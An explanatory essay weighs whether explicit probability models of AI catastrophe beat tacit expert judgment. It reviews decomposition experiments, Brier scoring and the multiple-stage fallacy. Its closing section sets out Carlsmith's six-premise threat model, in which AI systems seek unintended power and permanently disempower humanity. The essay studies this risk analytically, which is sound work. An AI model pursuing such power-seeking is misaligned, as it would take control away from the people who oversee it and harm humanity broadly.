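# Do explicit quantitative models show better reasoning about AI risk than tacit judgment?

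## What the question asks and what would answer it

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often express its dangers as the probability that AI systems will kill everyone, or take control of the world away from humans, by some date. This number is usually called p(doom). Some people list the things that would have to happen, put a probability on each and multiply, or they build spreadsheets and simulations that anyone can open. Others base their number on long experience with the field and say little about how they reached it. Most of the evidence on whether the explicit methods show better reasoning comes from outside AI, from psychology experiments, forecasting tournaments and research on expert judgment.

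Suppose Ruth and Tomas both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. Ruth has published a tree of six conditions for the catastrophe, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have been met: 80%, 90%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 80%. Multiplied together, they give 10.4%. Tomas has built AI systems for forty years, and when pressed to justify his estimate, he can point to little besides that experience. What can an observer infer about Ruth from her tree?

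Ruth and Tomas gave the same number, so any fair scoring rule will give them the same score on this question, whether or not a catastrophe happens. Any reason to trust Ruth more must therefore come from how building models affects people's judgment on other questions, or from what sort of people build them.

Both characters have real counterparts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) multiplied probabilities for six premises, and later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a "10% to 20% chance" that AI systems take over and called the figure a "wild guess", as Nolan (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

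### Explicit, tacit, holistic

An *explicit model* is a written set of assumptions, numbers and rules for combining them that produces an estimate another person can recompute. Ruth's tree is an explicit model because anyone can multiply her six numbers and get her answer. A reader who thinks the 50% on line four should be 10% can change it and see that the result drops to about 2%.

A *tacit judgment* is an estimate drawn from experience or pattern recognition whose basis the judge cannot fully state. A *holistic estimate* is a single direct estimate of the whole question, made without estimating its parts separately. The two often go together, as in Tomas's 10%, but they don't have to. Someone could write thirty pages of argument and then pick 10% directly, which would be holistic but not especially tacit. Ruth's 50% on line four may be just as tacit as Tomas's 10%. Her tree shows how the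 inputs are combined, but the inputs are still her opinions. An explicit model whose inputs are opinions is a *judgmental model*.

The modeller Epstein would say that Tomas has a model too, because anyone who makes a projection is using one (*Why Model?*, 2008). The model is usually implicit, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency or followed to their consequences. So the only choice is whether to write it down. Doing so lets others replicate the result, and it lets the modeller vary the inputs over a wide range to see which of them matter. Epstein sees no way to do that with a model in the head. This is a good case for writing models down, but Epstein doesn't claim that people who do so predict better. He lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, and adds that, in policy, models "do not obviate the need for judgment".

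### Four grades of explicitness

"She has a model" can mean very different things. It helps to keep four grades apart.

1. **A bare number.** Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%; Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure "sounds scientific" and adds authority to a claim without data behind it. AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a table of individuals' estimates, notes that many of them come with disclaimers: the number changes from day to day, or was quick and dirty.

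2. **A decomposition with opinions for inputs.** *Decomposition* means estimating the parts of a question separately and combining them by a rule, such as multiplication. Ruth's tree belongs here.

3. **A simulation.** Ranges, or whole probability distributions, take the place of single numbers, and a computer works out the spread of results. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk, describes one with roughly 150 components, built around Carlsmith's premises. A user can move sliders, weight different experts and watch the answer change.

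4. **A formula fitted to data.** A car insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. The risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid is a more surprising case, since nobody has recorded such an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that astronomers can observe thousands of small impacts, work out how frequency falls as energy rises, and extrapolate to the large ones.

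Evidence about one grade doesn't necessarily apply to another. Suppose an insurer's formula predicts better than an experienced underwriter. Its advantage may come from the accident records behind it, and Ruth has no records. Her tree is also written-out arithmetic, but she chose its numbers herself, whereas the formula's weights came from past cases. Similarly, a finding that people do badly when they split questions into parts would not be evidence against the insurer's formula.

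The simulation is the easiest of the four to misclassify, because its inputs are opinions even though it looks like engineering. It treats uncertainty more carefully than six single numbers can, but opinions in this field are unusually far apart. According to the project's own account, one expert may put 15% on a proposition where another puts 80%, a gap that would be uncommon between two meteorologists forecasting rain. The modellers responded by adding a distribution for the disagreement among experts, which makes the disagreement visible but can't show which expert is right.

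Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a fitted formula for AI catastrophe is possible. Such a formula needs a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases whose frequency (the *base rate*) can serve as a starting estimate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. If they are right, every number for AI catastrophe belongs to one of the other three grades, and the success of fitted formulas elsewhere gives us very little reason to trust it.

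### Two claims that are easy to run together

"Explicit models show better reasoning" covers two claims.

The *causal claim* is that building a model makes a person more accurate than they would have been without it. Bates makes this claim in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a statistical model of AI catastrophe, arguing that intuition misleads people when they combine several conditional probabilities and that a systematic statistical model guards against this. The forecaster Hickman argues in *How Not To Predict The Future* that practice at splitting questions up and putting numbers on the parts gradually trains a forecaster's intuition, so the benefit may appear in later judgments rather than in the output of any particular model.

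The *indicator claim* is that people who build models tend to be better reasoners, whether or not building the models helped them. This could be true simply because careful people like building models.

The causal claim and the indicator claim can each be true without the other. For example, modelling might help everybody a little but appeal most to people who reason poorly without it, in which case those who model could still reason worse than those who don't. The cleanest test of the causal claim is to randomly assign people to build a model or answer directly, then compare their accuracy. Testing the indicator claim requires comparing people who choose to model with people who don't, so random assignment wouldn't work because it removes that choice.

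If the indicator claim is true, how much seeing a model should change an observer's opinion of its author depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which is the rate at which good reasoners publish models divided by the rate at which poor reasoners do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of good reasoners publish models and 40% of poor ones do. The ratio is then 1.5. An observer who has no idea whether Ruth is a good reasoner starts with even odds, 1 to 1. Seeing the tree raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. The same result follows from counting people. Of 100 good and 100 poor reasoners, 60 and 40 publish, so 60 of the 100 models come from good reasoners.

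A move from 50% to 60% is small but still informative. Knowing only that most good reasoners publish models doesn't justify even that move, because poor reasoners may publish them just as often. If 60% of each group published models, the observer should stay at 50%.

By the same figures, if 60% of good reasoners and 40% of others publish a model, the probability that Tomas reasons well drops to 40% because he hasn't published one. But suppose models are rare, and only 6% of good reasoners and 4% of others publish them. Ruth's tree still raises her probability to 60%, since the ratio is still 1.5, while Tomas's lack of a published model lowers his only to about 49.5%. When few people of any kind publish models, not having published one is very weak evidence of poor reasoning.

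The ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. If Ruth's employer expects a spreadsheet with every report, her tree is evidence of where she works rather than of how well she reasons. The ratio can fall over time. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists reputation and attention among the common motives for making predictions. Once readers give credit for models, people who reason poorly have a motive to publish them, and the 40% rises towards the 60%.

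### Measuring accuracy

Testing both claims requires a measure of accuracy, but a single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was accurate. If Ruth says 70% and the event doesn't happen, her forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

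Good scores have two ingredients. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Imagine ten questions in two batches of five. In the first batch four events happen, in the second only one, and three forecasters answer like this:

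| Forecaster | First batch (4 of 5 happen) | Second batch (1 of 5 happens) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% each | 50% each | 0.25 |
| Graded | 80% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
| Bold | 100% each | 0% each | 0.20 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated, since half of all the events happened, but Flat's forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Graded and Bold sort the questions equally well. Bold is overconfident and gets the full penalty of 1 on two questions out of ten, but still scores better overall than Flat. A method could plausibly correct Bold's overconfidence without improving the sorting, so it matters whether an experiment measured overconfidence or sorting.

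The score is nearly useless for rare events. If no catastrophe comes, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, a difference that a single ordinary question about an election would outweigh. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the score, which is why Harford says that setting a deadline and waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic".

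A long record on other questions doesn't fix this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousand-fold. In their example, the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but no human forecaster makes close to that many either.

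### The argument to test

Someone who sees Ruth's tree and therefore trusts her 10% above Tomas's is relying on three premises.

1. Explicit modelling improves accuracy, or marks out people who are accurate anyway.
2. This carries over to AI risk, where feedback is scarce.
3. A published model shows the reasoning that produced its author's belief.

The first premise needs only one of the two claims, causal or indicator, to be true, and researchers can test it on any questions whose answers become known. The second premise is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we would make of a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't be persuaded, because nothing suggests that skill at forecasting elections extends that far. One reply is that forecasts about smaller AI risks can be checked. Harford mentions a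 project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for scoring expert predictions, which asks for forecasts of AI disasters on a scale that begins at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People would survive disasters of that size and could check the forecasts. The results may be informative about larger risks, but that is also an assumption, and it would be hard to check against the larger risks themselves.

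People tend to grant the third premise without noticing it. Someone may hold a belief first and then build a tree to explain it, even though the tree looks like a transcript of their thinking. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and offers them mainly to communicate best guesses and make disagreement productive. Hickman used two trees for the same question about AI catastrophe and got 16.1% from one and 1.7% from the other. A reader who saw only one of them would have badly misjudged what Hickman thought. Hickman's advice is to try several decompositions, average them with more weight on the ones that make sense, "and then go with your gut", so the final estimate is still a tacit judgment.

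Bare numbers can mislead in the same way. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Hinton, he replied that the figure had never been a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. If so, scoring the figure as a forecast or comparing it with the output of a tree uses it in a way Hinton did not intend.

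The argument is about trust in the modeller. Even if Ruth's tree met none of the argument's premises, it could still be worth publishing for its *legibility*, which is how easily other people can see, check and dispute the steps of her reasoning.

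## When splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate

Psychologists have tested whether splitting an estimate makes it more accurate since the 1970s, with questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film people in the United States used in 1970. Few people have any idea, but most can work towards an answer in steps. The steps below come from a real experiment, but the guesses are invented. If the country had 200 million people in families of four, it had 50 million families. If 80% of families owned a camera, and a quarter of those owned a Polaroid, then 10 million families bought Polaroid film. At five packs each, nine-tenths of them colour, they used 45 million packs of colour film. The true answer was 51 million, but because the guesses are invented, the close match isn't evidence that splitting helps.

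*Multiplicative decomposition* means splitting a quantity into parts that multiply together. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested this by giving 151 students up to five estimation questions. About half of the students, chosen at random, estimated each answer directly. The rest estimated the parts, and the researchers did the arithmetic. The researchers scored each answer by its *error ratio*, which is the larger of the guess and the truth divided by the smaller. A perfect guess scores 1, and if the truth is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5.

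Splitting an estimate into parts gave a lower median error ratio in 11 of 13 comparisons, tied in one, and did very slightly worse in the other. It helped most on the questions students knew least about. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families. For the weight of tobacco the country produced, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of guesses built from parts.

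Two of the researchers and another professor, not the students, designed these splits. They did so without knowing the answers, and chose parts that people were likely to know something about. In a side test, 11 students who devised their own splits did worse on both questions than 11 who were given ready-made ones, though with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

### How errors in the parts combine

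When an estimate is split into parts, the errors in the parts partly cancel out, but not enough for splitting to reliably make the estimate more accurate.

Suppose a quantity is the product of three parts, A × B × C. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the error in the logarithm of the product is the sum of the errors in the logarithms of the parts. Call those errors a, b and c. The variance of their sum, which is the square of its typical size, is

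Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c) + 2 × [Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, c) + Cov(b, c)]

The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction and zero if they are unrelated. It equals their correlation multiplied by the typical size of each.

Suppose someone's direct guess has a typical log error of 1.0 (in natural logarithms), a factor of about 2.7. They know the three parts better, with a typical error of 0.4 on each, a factor of about 1.5. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance of the total is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48. The typical error is then √0.48 ≈ 0.69, a factor of about 2, so splitting helps. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, each of the three pairs adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.256 to the variance. That raises the variance to about 1.25 and the typical error to 1.12, a factor of about 3.1. The person would then do better to guess directly,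 even though they know each part as well as before. Splitting helps in this example only if the correlation is below about 0.54.

Even with independent errors, the product is less certain than any one of its parts. Splitting therefore helps only when the person knows the parts much better than the whole. If the three independent errors were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the combined error would be 1.04, and splitting would no longer be worth doing.

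Correlated errors are also easy to make. Anyone who overestimates how much Americans smoked will probably overestimate both the share who smoked and the number of cigarettes each smoker had. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the simplest case, in which multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high produces an answer that is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one part were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the answer would be only 4% too low.

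Estimates made by adding parts together can have the same problem. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues asked 87 people how many telephone calls they had made at work, splitting the question by place or time for some of them. Splitting increased over-reporting in every comparison. If people tend to overstate each small category a little, those errors add up in the total.

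### Large numbers and small ones

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting mainly helps with quantities that are both uncertain and very large. People have little feel for numbers in the tens of millions and tend to guess something smaller that sounds more reasonable. A misprint in the 1975 paper accidentally illustrated this lack of feel for large numbers. It gave the number of postcards sent to a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

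They first reexamined data from the 1975 study and from a 1988 experiment in which MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked sixteen similar questions. Six of the 1988 questions had answers of more than seven digits and a wide spread of guesses. On those, splitting cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and more similar guesses, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. In the 1975 data, the ratio fell from 18.0 to 5.7 on three extreme questions and from 5.4 to 2.3 on one less extreme question.

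Since MacGregor and Armstrong drew these dividing lines through data that already existed, the new experiment they ran next is a better test. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper, assigned them at random to direct or split versions of ten questions, and collected 1,078 estimates. These were the average error ratios:

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True answer | Direct | Split |
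|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
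| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped on five of the six large quantities and hurt on three of the four small ones. The gains on area, accidents and wheat were too large to be chance, but those on shoes and trousers could well have been. For the large quantities, the median improvement was three- or fourfold, using the normal meaning of "fold", which is one error ratio divided by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement as roughly twenty-fold because they subtracted one ratio from the other.

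The average error ratio reported for car accidents also looks too low. The true number of accidents was 24 million. According to the quartiles in the same paper, a quarter of the split estimates were below about 1.2 million, at least twenty times too low, and another quarter were above about 63 million. Those two groups alone would bring the average error ratio to about 2.7, so the reported 1.9 can't be right. Splitting still made the estimates much more accurate. Three-quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million.

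The opposite happened with Argentine immigrants. Half of the direct guesses fell between about 2,000 and 20,000, a range that includes the true answer of 2,800. The split version had people start by estimating the population of the United States, a nine-digit number, to reach a four-digit answer. Their median estimate of the population was off by a factor of two, and half of the resulting answers fell between about 4,000 and 550,000. In *Divide and Conquer?*, a study of decomposed probability distributions, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) avoided this problem by telling people the population.

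This makes it hard to say how much of the harm came from the small size of the answers and how much from poor splits. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge that size also depends on the unit, since the distance from New York to San Francisco is a much larger number in inches than in miles. Before the new experiment, they changed their threshold for "extreme" from more than seven digits to seven or more. Under the old threshold, the area of the United States, one of the clearest successes, would have counted as a small quantity.

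How much people know about the parts may be a better guide to whether splitting helps than the size of the quantity. For six of the ten questions, MacGregor and Armstrong checked whether people's estimates of the parts varied less than their direct estimates of the whole. The parts varied less in the questions about the coin, the presidents and the wheat, and splitting helped on two of these and made a trivial difference on the third. Splitting hurt on the other three questions, about *TV Guide*, bank failures and Argentine immigrants, where estimates of the parts didn't vary less. Six questions are very few, but this pattern fits what the error arithmetic predicts.

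MacGregor and Armstrong's proposed rule uses both tests. An analyst should first ask people how well they know the quantity. If they know it poorly, about twenty people should guess it directly, and splitting is worth considering if the top quarter of their guesses average seven digits or more. The analyst should then compare the spread of the direct guesses with the spread of estimates for the parts and for the recombined answer, and keep the direct guesses if they vary less. The later *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* adds that forecasters can split the same problem in several ways and combine the answers. It recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the whole.

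Splitting also made people less confident. Those who guessed directly gave their answers an average 38.9% chance of being within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% of the answers were that close. Those who worked through the steps gave theirs an average 32.6% chance, and 9.0% were that close. The gap between confidence and success shrank from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, but only because confidence fell. Splitting helped people avoid errors as large as a factor of fifty, but it didn't put more of their answers within 10% of the truth.

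### Sales forecasts and order decisions

Companies regularly use decomposition, for instance when they forecast sales as market size multiplied by market share. In *Judgmental forecasting*, Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) reviewed the previous 25 years of work on forecasts that rely on human judgment. They found only a few cases in which anyone had compared split forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole directly. They write that many other proposals rested on "an act of faith" that splitting must improve accuracy, or on the fact that it leaves an audit trail and makes a forecast easier to defend.

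The controlled tests they did find were mostly favourable. Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, had people forecast a series from its past figures with a graphical tool. They estimated the trend, then the seasonal pattern, then whatever was left, and the tool removed each component from the display once they had estimated it. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided judgment, and better than those of a standard statistical method. People had a lot of help from the tool, however, so the gain may not be due to splitting alone. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005), in *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, studied series disturbed by several special events at once. Forecasters did better when they had to estimate the effect of each event separately.

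The same review repeats Goodwin and Wright's 1993 warning that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if there are so many of them that people get tired.

Later experiments on business decisions also had mixed results. *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* (Lee and Siemsen, 2017) studied how people decide how much stock to buy before they know how much they can sell. People either chose an order directly or gave a sales forecast, an estimate of its uncertainty and the share of demand they wanted to be sure of meeting. Splitting the decision this way could improve orders, but not reliably when demand was very uncertain, because random errors in judgment grew too large. It also lost its advantage when an unsold item cost more than a missed sale, because the right order is then below the middle forecast and people aimed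 too high. When a computer suggested quantities, splitting worked better more generally.

High uncertainty favoured splitting in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments and counted against it here, but the two kinds of uncertainty differ. The number of car accidents last year is a fixed fact, and people who don't know it may know other things that help them work it out. Demand for newspapers varies from day to day, and dividing the decision into three gives nobody more information about tomorrow's demand.

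People also find it hard to account for connections between the parts. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas had students and professional forecasters predict demand for related products, either one by one or as a total. When demand for one product helped predict demand for another, people missed the connection, and forecasting the total directly had an advantage.

The newest evidence comes from *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), which put 240 people into 60 groups of four to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Half of the groups, chosen at random, had to break each problem into parts, and the others had to combine their members' initial guesses. The groups that split the problem were more accurate, though the difference was modest and uncertain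 (0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.61). In another experiment, 160 people all used decomposition, half of them alone and half in groups. Both the individuals and the groups improved on their first guesses, but the groups improved more, and they more often made remarks such as "too little" or "too much" about an intermediate figure. Someone who builds and publishes a tree of estimates alone doesn't get that kind of correction until readers respond.

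### Splitting the probability of an event

In all of these tasks, people estimated amounts. Experiments on estimating the probabilities of events are closer to Ruth's problem, but there are fewer of them and their results conflict.

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions either directly or by combining estimates conditioned on a related event. The split answers were more accurate, and they were also more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. But this method takes a weighted average, and errors affect an average differently from a product. Suppose a football team has a 70% chance of winning if it stays dry and a 40% chance if it rains, and the chance of rain is exactly 50%. The team's overall chance is 55%. If the 70% and the 40% are each typically off by 10 percentage points, independently,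 the average is typically off by only about 7. Averaging also pulls extreme answers towards the middle, which helps people who are overconfident. A tree like Ruth's gets neither benefit, because she multiplies her numbers.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, tested a method much closer to hers. Their 36 participants forecast combinations of real events, both directly and by giving the probability of one event and then of another if the first happened. The forecasts calculated from these parts were no better calibrated than the direct ones and no better at separating what happened from what didn't. Participants' direct forecasts were also about as good for combinations as for single events. This surprised Wright and colleagues, who took it as evidence against "divide and conquer",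 which assumes that people struggle to judge a complex question whole. This one small study of untrained people found no sign that splitting helps, though it can't rule out a modest benefit.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, in which people predicted decisions by thinking through the decision-maker's position. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain considered whether, within 30 days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. For each event, participants estimated the probability directly, then the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, then the actual chance of success. The researchers combined the last two answers using four formulas.

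Three of the formulas had better Brier scores than the direct forecasts. The fourth, which predicted with certainty that the person would act whenever the chance of success was above the threshold, did worse. All four used the same inputs, so whether splitting helped depended on the formula. The gains may also have had little to do with insight into May or Nadal. One of the successful formulas can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, whatever the inputs. That protects poor forecasters from confident mistakes but stops good ones from earning the best scores. Consistent with this, Gomez and colleagues found that recombining helped the worst participants and harmed the best. About half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than a flat 50% would have. To test whether splitting added any knowledge, the researchers would have had to compare the recombined forecasts with direct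 forecasts simply moved towards 50%.

### From film packs to AI catastrophe

Applied literally, MacGregor and Armstrong's rule doesn't call for a tree for Ruth's question, because although her subject is uncertain, 10% isn't an extreme number. They expected splitting to help with very small values too, such as the one-in-100-million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, but they tested only large ones. Splitting could therefore be more helpful to someone who puts the risk from AI at one in ten million, a number as hard to picture as the size of the annual wheat harvest.

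The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* makes a similar complaint about the studies in Lawrence and colleagues' review, arguing that separating a sales trend from a seasonal pattern is very different from multiplying the probabilities of several events. It suggests that four forecasters could run a useful test in under six hours by making 70 forecasts, some split and some direct.

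Even with a good test on ordinary events, AI risk would still differ in structure from questions like the one about film packs. The number of packs equals the number of Polaroid owners multiplied by the average number each one used, so that split leaves nothing out. A list of steps towards an AI catastrophe can omit a route, and then the answer will be wrong even if every number on the list is right. The researchers could also check each split in the table against a known answer, which nobody can do for AI risk.

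The error arithmetic still applies, so a reader can ask whether Ruth knows the six parts of her tree much better than the whole. A reader can also ask whether a mistake on one part would probably come with similar mistakes on the others, since someone who is generally too gloomy about technology may well be too gloomy in all six estimates.

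## Multiplied probabilities and Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

Ruth's tree relies on a theorem, the *chain rule*, which gives the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same rule works for any number of events. They don't have to be independent, because each factor is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. So the multiplication is sound, and people can only dispute the numbers and whether the outcome requires every event on the list.

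Small changes to the probabilities compound quickly. Six stages at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give 1.6%. Someone who believes 90% but cautiously writes 80% at each stage ends up with roughly half the final estimate, though none of the six numbers looks unreasonable.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He got this figure by giving Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages, from the early free-for-all to the party convention. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win it.

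In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate a more general error: making an event look improbable by listing many stages and giving each too low a probability. This error, which Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, combines three mistakes.

The most important mistake is failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one in ten candidates who look like Trump in August is a very strong campaigner with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and that the other nine have a 45% chance. An observer who can't tell them apart should give a candidate just under a 50% chance of passing any stage on its own. Multiplying that chance across six stages gives 1.5%. But the true chance of passing all six is about 6%, because the strong candidates tend to pass every stage. A candidate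 who has passed four stages is probably one of the strong ones, and has a 59% chance of passing the last two. Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should condition still find it hard to change their minds enough, since imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

People also avoid assigning high probabilities. The market's 74% implied something like 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other. Without a market to support them, those numbers would have seemed overconfident, especially to readers who know that people are often wrong when they say 90%. Someone who won't assign probabilities that high can push the estimate for any outcome towards zero by adding stages.

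The remaining mistake is to ignore other routes to the outcome and so list stages that don't all have to happen. Yudkowsky doesn't think this made Silver's forecast much worse.

One nomination can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low number may have been reasonable at the time. Comparing 25% with 74% also isn't entirely fair to Silver, because by March traders had seen how easily Trump passed each stage, whereas Silver's estimates had to cover every way of passing, including narrowly.

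### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky advised against ever reasoning this way, and in the post he singled out a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman had multiplied the chances of everything that must go right for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) to work.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that every probability in the calculation already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, the chance that reviving someone in a computer simulation would be too expensive was set low, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. Kaufman could find no other realistic route to revival. He also wasn't looking for reasons to reject cryonics, since he had hoped it would work and had decided in advance what probability would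 persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded that conditioning on several imagined surprises is hard, and that this is a reason to trust such models less. His first version also had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing, which he later reduced. He had made one of the mistakes, but he could find and fix it because the numbers were written down.

Kaufman's evidence that the method works in general comes from business. Companies predict what share of people will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each step, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can count how many past customers got through each step, so its calculation is closer to an insurer's formula than to Ruth's tree or Kaufman's estimate for cryonics.

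A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes it easy to confuse a method with the mistakes people make when using it. Critics could then dismiss a probability tree by naming the fallacy, without saying which of the tree's numbers is too low.

### Listing routes can inflate a probability

Listing alternative ways an event could happen can produce the opposite error. If a disaster could happen in any of ten independent ways, and someone gives each a 5% chance, the overall chance is about 40%. Someone who feels it would be arrogant to go below 5% can make almost any disaster look likely by thinking of more ways for it to happen. In Kaufman's example of the resulting inconsistency, a person gives a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the chance of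 war must be above 50%.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people *fault trees*, diagrams of the possible reasons why a car won't start, and asked how often each reason would be to blame. Some people saw a tree with several major branches missing. They should have added the probability of those causes to the branch for all other problems, but they added far too little of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, though they certainly knew about the missing causes.

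Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with *support theory*, the idea that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. *Unpacking* a description, by naming the possibilities it contains, brings more of them to mind and makes the whole seem more likely. In one of their experiments, students estimated a 58% chance that a random death was due to natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

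So the structure of a tree can raise or lower the estimate. Listing conditions that must all hold tends to make an event look unlikely, while listing ways it could happen tends to make it look likely. Even people who know about a route can overlook it when it is left off the list.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known tree for AI risk has the first of these shapes. Carlsmith published it in 2021 while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers the risk that by 2070 AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Each of the six premises is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

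1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. The number is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by colleagues' research, and readers are welcome to replace it.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People have strong reasons to build them. The missing 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems can do the work instead.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use. Carlsmith is unsure partly because training might remove much of the problem and testing might reveal the rest.
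4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some of these systems, once in use, seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Smaller accidents may give people time to react, but competition pushes the other way.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so much more would still have to go wrong.
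6. **Catastrophe (95%).** Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

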